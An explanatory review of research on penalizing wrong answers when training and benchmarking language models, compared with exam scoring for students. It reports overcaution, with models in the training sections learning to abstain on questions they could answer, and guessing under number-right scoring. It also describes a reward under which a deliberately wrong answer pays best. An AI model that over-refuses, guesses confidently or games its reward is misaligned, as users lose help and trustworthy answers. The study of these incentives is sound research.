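| Penalty in training | Answering threshold | Maths: answered | Maths: right, of answered | Medicine: answered | Medicine: right, of answered |
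|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6% | 95.8% | under 1% | too few to say |

As the penalty rose, the models answered fewer questions and got a larger share of those right, and that share was always above the threshold, as decision theory predicts.

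A high share of right answers doesn't prove that a model abstained on the right questions. To check, Mohamadi and colleagues looked at how the model trained without a penalty did on the questions that the others skipped. On the maths questions that the penalty-1 model skipped, the no-penalty model got only 34% right, compared with 88% overall. At that accuracy, answering them would have lost the penalty-1 model about 0.3 points per question. Baldiga's participants, by contrast, skipped questions even though answering them would have gained points on average.

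The model trained with a penalty of 10 gave up more right answers. The unpenalized model got 75% right on the maths questions that the penalized model skipped. That is still below the 91% accuracy above which answering scores better than skipping, so skipping them raised the penalized model's score on average.

Matching the training penalty to the scoring penalty matters most when the scoring penalty is large. With a scoring penalty of 1, the maths model trained without a penalty averaged 0.78 points per question, and the one trained with a penalty of 1 averaged 0.82. With a scoring penalty of 10, the model trained without a penalty averaged −0.20, and the one trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.39.

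Developers can also use abstentions to decide which model should answer. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each maths question to the most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one whenever a model abstained. This method answered 90.0% of questions correctly, with an average of 1.58 attempts per question. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the unpenalized model got 91.1% right but needed about ten times as many attempts.

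### When a model stops answering

The medical model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on almost everything. That was reasonable, because at that penalty answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 91%, and none of the medical models got more than 87% of its answers right.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A penalty of 20 produced a model that never answered. This was a real failure, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 points per puzzle under the penalty of 20, while always abstaining scores zero. The penalty-10 model also came close to never answering. Around step 80 of training, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%.

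Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can get stuck. Take an invented training set in which the model gets half the questions right 95% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. With a penalty of 4, the average rewards per question are:

- −1.375 for answering everything
- 0 for abstaining on everything
- 0.375 for answering only the easy half.

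If the model's decision to answer doesn't yet depend much on the question, the quickest way to raise its reward is to answer fewer questions of every kind. Its average reward then climbs from −1.375 towards zero. A developer watching that number would see steady improvement while the model was learning to skip easy questions too.

Once the model rarely answers, the training signal for answering becomes weak. If the model answers with probability a, the signal is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Developers often add a term to the reward that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor.

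Che and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything lost points. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. The model could still answer them, because it got 94% to 97% right when forced to respond. In a control experiment, they removed the rewards and penalties on the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones, so it was the penalties on hard questions that had made it stop.

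A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. In the single run that Che and colleagues tried, it started answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

Che and colleagues' experiment made collapse likely because they chose training questions that met their theory's conditions and made the model choose between answering and refusing with the first token (roughly, word) of its reply, before any reasoning. Other training with penalties has gone better. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a penalty of 1 and reports that abstention rose during training on one group of questions and fell on another, which does not fit a collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL*'s training data may have made answering worthwhile on average.

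Some researchers adjust the reward for abstaining to prevent collapse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets this reward at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right. At a 30% chance, abstaining earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average. At 80%, abstaining earns only 0.2. The method also changes the reward during training if the model starts abstaining too often. *TIAR* (2026) also bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model gets the question right. Developers can do this because the model answers the same question many times, whereas an examiner couldn't easily do it for each student.

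### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one maths model with a randomly chosen penalty stated in each prompt. When the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, the model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the random ones, did slightly better. The model trained on random penalties had apparently learned a compromise between them that depended little on the prompt.

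Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, got an even weaker response. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with thresholds drawn at random between 0 and 100%, and stated each threshold and its penalty in the prompt. The model's abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold. It abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues thought the constantly changing thresholds had made the training signal too noisy.

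He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause. Wu and colleagues had used a common training method called GRPO. It collects a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight replies are wrong and four are abstentions:

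| Penalty | Rewards | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 and 0 | −0.5 and +0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| 9 | −9 and 0 | −4.5 and +4.5 | −1 and +1 |

The division removes information about the size of the penalty. The model still learns that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of this information, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

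Che and colleagues show that this changes the threshold for a model that seldom answers. If each group contains at most one answer, a right answer pushes the model towards answering exactly as strongly as a wrong one pushes it away. The model then learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose. A penalty of 9 should set the threshold at 90%, but a model with a 70% chance of being right would still learn to answer.

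He and colleagues removed the division. Questions with large penalties then had far more influence on training than the rest, so the researchers gradually shrank the rewards for high thresholds over time. At a threshold of 90%, for example, the rewards of 1 and −9 ended up as 0.1 and −0.9, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

This training produced a single model that responded to the threshold in its prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model stopped responding to the threshold. On competition mathematics, the model also responded to thresholds above 90%, which were not included in its training. Moon's much smaller training trial, which used a different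 method, had not produced consistent behaviour at new thresholds.

The model's accuracy tracked changes in the threshold better than it matched the threshold itself. At a threshold of 90%, only 81% of its answers were right on average. On a set of obscure factual questions, the model overestimated what it knew, and its share of right answers fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points.

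The division can't explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result, because their training method didn't include it. They trained their single model on about 38,000 questions (counting repeats), compared with 150,000 for He and colleagues' model, and their model probably answered most of its questions correctly. It may have had too few chances to learn when to abstain.

### Rewarding honest confidence

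A developer can avoid the choice between answering and abstaining altogether by having the model answer every question and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the reward

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − 1 or 0)²

The squared part is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the model has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². On the question it gets right 30% of the time, its average reward is 0.09. The average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports that probability as its confidence.

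Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the developer rewarded only the confidence, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Combined with the reward for a right answer, it would give an honest model −0.31 on average on the 30% question, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

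Damani and colleagues trained the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other datasets. A calibration error of 0.37 means stated confidence and accuracy differed by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training reward | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: right | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
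| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the kind of question it had practised, the model became very well calibrated and lost almost no accuracy. Test research suggests that a proper scoring rule and a lot of practice with feedback would have this effect. On unfamiliar questions its calibration error was still 21 points, though training on right answers alone had made the error larger than it was with no training.

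Wu and colleagues arrived at the same reward by averaging their penalty rewards over all possible thresholds. Training with this reward worked much better than stating the threshold. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after ordinary training, and accuracy was slightly higher. On SimpleQA's factual questions, which were nothing like the training data, the error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. The model got only 6% of those questions right, so it was still badly overconfident.

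With a model like this, a developer can apply any threshold outside the model, as Moon did. Che and colleagues recommend this approach because a model that must always answer can't learn to stop answering, but they would give right answers more weight than Damani and colleagues did. Under the p² reward, raising the chance of being right from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the reward, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. Under number-right scoring, both add 0.1. The p² reward therefore gives a model little incentive to improve on the questions it finds hardest, which is a milder version of the problem with penalties.

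It isn't clear whether training models to state their confidence works better than training them to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separately trained maths models with one trained on stated confidence. The two approaches performed about equally when errors carried little or no penalty. At a penalty of 10, the confidence model answered 43% of the questions correctly and the separately trained model 63%, with nearly the same share of wrong answers. Part of that gap may come from rounding. He and colleagues found that a similar model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 points. If Mohamadi and colleagues' confidence model did the same, the 91% threshold would have rejected every answer with a stated confidence below 100%.

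He and colleagues' own comparison had mixed results. Averaged over all thresholds and questions, the confidence approach scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214 points) but lower with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.236 against 0.261).

Some newer methods combine the two ideas. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models that answer from retrieved documents. It adds a Brier penalty to the reward for answers and bases the reward for abstaining on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. It reduced calibration error by an average of 31% across two models and three datasets.

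### What AI companies report

Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, contributed to the studies by Wu and colleagues and by He and colleagues, but the models trained in those studies are far smaller than the leading ones. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the developers of leading reasoning models have not documented the rewards they use in training.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so it would score higher than Mythos 5 under number-right scoring, but its net score is slightly lower.

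## Where the comparison between students and language models holds and fails

In their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues treat exam penalties as a precedent for penalizing language models' errors. They list India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. The parallel is close in some respects, but most exam penalties had a different purpose, and students differ from models in ways that change a penalty's effect. Kalai and colleagues point out some of these differences, and others are inferences from the evidence about students and models.

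### Cancelling lucky guesses or deterring errors

The old SAT's penalty only cancelled the gains from blind guessing, which put the answering threshold at 20%. The Indian exams have thresholds of 20% or 25%. Kalai and colleagues suggest thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% for models. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents, uses a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%. A student who is 40% sure of an answer should give it on every exam in the preprint's list whose penalty follows the formula, while an equally confident model should abstain under all of these AI proposals except the zero-penalty version.

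Kalai and colleagues don't discuss this difference in purpose, but it limits how far human tests can serve as a precedent. The formula-scoring penalty follows from the number of options, whereas a penalty of 9 has to come from a judgement that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Research on quarter-point deductions can't confirm that judgement.

Some AI researchers use penalties differently. *Check The Scoreboard* applied the classic formula to multiple-choice questions, and the formula barely changed the models' ranking.

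Formula scoring makes little difference on open-ended questions, because blind guesses are rarely right. OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives the example of a model that guesses someone's birthday and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,000 such questions, guessing would produce about 8 right answers on average, or 0.3% of the total. Formula scoring would cancel this gain by deducting 1/364 of a point for each wrong answer, a penalty too small to notice.

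*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that under number-right scoring, random guessing on multiple-choice questions has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model knows. On open questions, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some useful information. Models often do, so number-right scoring still rewards guessing on open questions, but it mostly rewards informed guesses, which formula scoring was never meant to discourage.

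The harm a wrong answer does depends on the situation. For example, Kalai and colleagues write in their preprint that inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the capacity of an elevator, and that overstating the capacity on a sign is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student revise. They consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which differ by problem, application and user. Instead, they propose stating a threshold in each prompt, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that everyone at least knows the rule.

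Large penalties also make mistakes by the examiner more costly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions on MMLU. Suppose a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 6% of questions. A model that knows every answer would score:

- 0.94 under number-right scoring
- 0.92 with a penalty of 1/3
- 0.40 with a penalty of 9.

At a threshold of 95%, this perfect model would score best by never answering, because its answers match the key only 94% of the time. This calculation isn't from the paper, and not every error in a question makes the key wrong. But the calculation suggests that evaluators who want thresholds of 90% or more need to remove errors from their questions much more thoroughly than most exam writers need to.

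### Luck matters less on a long benchmark

The other traditional argument for penalties is that lucky guesses make scores less accurate. This problem is greatest on short tests, and in Direr's simulations it had mostly disappeared by about 80 questions, far fewer than the 4,326 in SimpleQA.

If a test-taker guesses blindly on a quarter of the questions, each with four options, luck typically moves the score by about 3.4 percentage points on a 40-question exam but only about 0.3 points on a 4,000-question benchmark. An examiner might accept some bias against cautious students to remove the larger error, but the smaller one hardly justifies that bias.

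Repeated runs of a large benchmark support this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 open-ended questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers ran a sample of models ten times each, and the standard deviation of every model's score was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, so they run each model only once. The repeats used the same questions, so they don't show how much scores would change with different ones, but a penalty wouldn't reduce that kind of error anyway.

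Some benchmarks are much smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a widely used index that combines nine evaluations, including one with 40 physics problems and one with 66 command-line tasks. Even there, penalties would do little to reduce luck, because a model can hardly solve such tasks by guessing. Artificial Analysis averages out some of the luck by running the physics problems five times and the command-line tasks three times, but an examiner can't give a student the same question five times and expect independent answers.

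If anything, the argument from incentives gets stronger as tests get longer. On 10 four-option questions, a model that guesses blindly has about a 6% chance of getting none right and scoring no higher than a model that abstains. On 1,000 questions, it will almost certainly gain between 200 and 300 points. A developer who chooses models by accuracy will therefore choose the guesser more reliably on a longer benchmark. This gives AI researchers a good reason to penalize wrong answers, though it isn't the reason psychometricians studied most.

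### Is caution a trait of a model?

Exam penalties are unfair to cautious people because caution is a fairly stable trait that differs between people who know the same things. In Baldiga's experiment, the gambles people accepted helped predict who would skip questions. If models have no such trait, a penalty can't be unfair to them in the same way.

How often a model abstains seems to depend heavily on the prompt. In Moon's experiment, adding one line to the prompt raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Nobody has shown that a single sentence of instructions changes students' behaviour that much.

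But two studies from July 2026 found more consistency in other kinds of decisions. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. They recorded how risky each participant judged a situation to be and how boldly they then acted. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

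The perfect agreement among the five depends on leaving out the model that didn't fit. With all six included, the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the others was only 0.33, which could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues also didn't test whether the order stayed the same when the tasks were reworded, which is where Moon found the largest changes.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, and varied how they presented the options. All twelve models were risk averse, though to different degrees. Moving an option to another place in the list could change how much a model favoured it, as could adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others. These changes altered how strongly a model preferred one option to another but seldom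 reversed the preference, and they affected its choices only when it was nearly indifferent.

That may help reconcile the findings. A model close to the threshold for answering is nearly indifferent between answering and abstaining, so a small change in presentation could change its choice. A model could therefore have a default attitude to risk and still abstain at very different rates under different prompts. This is a guess, though, and near-indifference alone probably can't explain a jump from 20% to 91%.

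The lesson about caution therefore applies less strongly to language models. Evaluators should expect scores under a penalty to reflect more than knowledge, as examiners learned to do. But evaluators can test the same model under several wordings, and a developer who finds it too timid can change it in ways a teacher can't change a student. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one model to chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

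### Unfair to whom?

When a penalty lowers the scores of women who know as much as men, some of those women lose places at university. Ranking a model too low harms its developer and people who choose a worse model as a result, but not the model itself.

Whether caution distorts a ranking depends on what the ranking is for. An examiner who wants to measure students' knowledge doesn't want their caution to affect their scores. Someone choosing a model to answer customers' questions wants to know how often it will give false answers, so its readiness to abstain is part of what the benchmark should measure. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), in which models describe people, places and other entities, number-right scoring would rank Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B equal because both gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time. But Llama gave false descriptions 30% of the time and Gemma 58.7%.

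For language models, the bias that worried examiners becomes an argument for penalties. But the models' ranking then depends on the size of the penalty, as AA-Omniscience results show. Jackson and colleagues told the models to answer only if confident, without giving a threshold, and scored them with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The scores for a penalty of 3 are calculated from the same results.

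| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 5 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | −6 | −50 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tie for first on accuracy, Claude Opus 4.1 is first with a penalty of 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which has far less knowledge than the others, is first with a penalty of 3. The preprint anticipates this problem. It argues that if evaluators don't state the threshold, only a model that is always right can be best in general, but if they do, one model could be best at every threshold.

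A large penalty can also favour models that are too cautious to be useful. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, with their penalty of 1, a program that never answered would have ranked above 33 of the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. Exam boards seldom face this problem, because a student who leaves everything blank gets zero and fails.

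### Scoring helps to produce the model

A student arrives at an exam with whatever they have learned, reads the scoring rule and decides how to respond. This is a little less true of students who are coached, such as Spanish medical graduates, who practise for years under one rule. But the exam itself doesn't change what students know or how they talk to their friends afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues note that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. Number-right scoring may therefore have shaped how a model answers long before a prompt gives it a scoring rule.

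*The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes between benchmarks, which influence which models developers select, and rewards, which shape models during training. New scoring rules for benchmarks would change selection, but they would change training only where developers also train on the benchmark's questions, as some do with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reform Kalai and colleagues propose may therefore have less effect than they hope unless developers also change their training rewards.

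*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining gave direct control over the balance between right answers and errors. Moderate rewards reduced errors without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. But severe penalties for wrong answers can make a model stop answering questions it could answer correctly. A model that learns to be too cautious in training may refuse to help everyone who uses it, whereas an overcautious student loses marks on one exam and still knows the answers.

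Exam research provides little evidence about this risk because it studied how penalties change test-takers' answers rather than the test-takers themselves. This is probably the most important way the comparison fails. The mathematics of the threshold still describes which behaviour earns the highest reward, but only training experiments can show whether a model will learn it.

### Are models always in exam mode?

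Kalai and colleagues take the exam comparison furthest when they write that "LLMs are always in exam mode". People guess on exams but learn elsewhere that confident mistakes have consequences. In the preprint's example, someone who makes up a birthday is soon embarrassed. Students also know when they are taking an exam, but a model usually gets benchmark questions in the same form as users' questions, with no sign that guessing is appropriate in one case and harmful in the other. If developers select models for guessing on benchmarks, the models will guess in conversation too.

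"Always" is too strong a description of how models behave. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. A student trying to maximize an ordinary exam score would answer every question. In Kalai and colleagues' own experiment, GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA until they told it that only right answers would count. Its developer had evidently trained it to be more cautious than number-right scoring rewards.

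The claim better describes the pressure on developers. Under OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, no answer is better than a wrong one, but a developer who follows them may fall in the rankings. That pressure has eased slightly now that Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its index and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If it still defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions a model didn't get right, a model with 40% right and 30% wrong improves its combined score on these two measures by answering another question only when its chance of being right is above about 59%. Most of the other 85% of the index depends on completing tasks or giving correct answers, so developers still have far more to gain from models that attempt everything.

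Open rubrics, which state the scoring in the prompt, are meant to let models distinguish exams from ordinary use. A model can learn to guess when a benchmark prompt states that only right answers count, and to be careful otherwise. But Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics, which don't state the scoring, are more realistic, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

This concession matters more for models than it would for students. Benchmarks are useful mainly because they predict how a model will behave for its users, while nobody expects an exam to show how a student answers casual questions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* kept its penalty of 4 out of the prompts to measure how the products abstain as sold. Hiding the penalty would be unfair in an exam. The preprint notes that students might object to an unspecified penalty, and the recruits who took the Army Alpha had good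 reason to object.

An open rubric therefore shows whether a model can adjust its caution on request, while a closed one shows how cautious it is by default. Kalai and colleagues' experiments don't establish that training a model on open rubrics would improve its default behaviour.

### Anxiety, time and confusion

*Check The Scoreboard* notes that drawbacks for students, such as test anxiety, have limited the adoption of alternative scoring schemes. It argues that AI researchers are well placed to use these schemes because language models don't experience such anxiety. This removes one objection to the schemes, though the evidence for that objection was mixed even among students.

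Time is also less of a problem, because an evaluator can let a model take longer, but has to pay for the computation. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on testing four models on SimpleQA at four thresholds. That is cheap compared with rewriting a national exam, but for evaluators who test many models on dozens of benchmarks, four times as many runs would be a noticeable expense.

The comparison does hold, however, for confusion about penalties. Students have lost marks by misunderstanding the rule, and models often respond poorly to stated penalties. An evaluator who adds a penalty to a prompt cannot assume that a model will apply it correctly, just as an exam board cannot assume that students will.

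### What carries over

People and language models are most clearly alike in answering almost every question once they know that blanks earn nothing. In Baldiga's experiment, almost everyone who faced no penalty for wrong answers did so. When Kalai and colleagues told models that only fully correct answers would earn credit, o4-mini left 0.4% of SimpleQA unanswered and GPT-5-mini only slightly more.

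Knowing the scoring rule seems essential. Many people still left blanks soon after the GRE dropped its penalty, just as GPT-5-mini often abstained when the prompt gave no rule. The habit came from old advice in people and from training in the model, but in both cases it kept them from doing what the scoring rewarded.

The threshold formula also applies to language models, because it depends only on the marks and the chance of being right. The result that a penalty can't change a ranking if everyone answers every question applies too. An evaluator who adds a penalty and finds that the ranking doesn't change should therefore check how often the models abstained before concluding that they are equally reliable.
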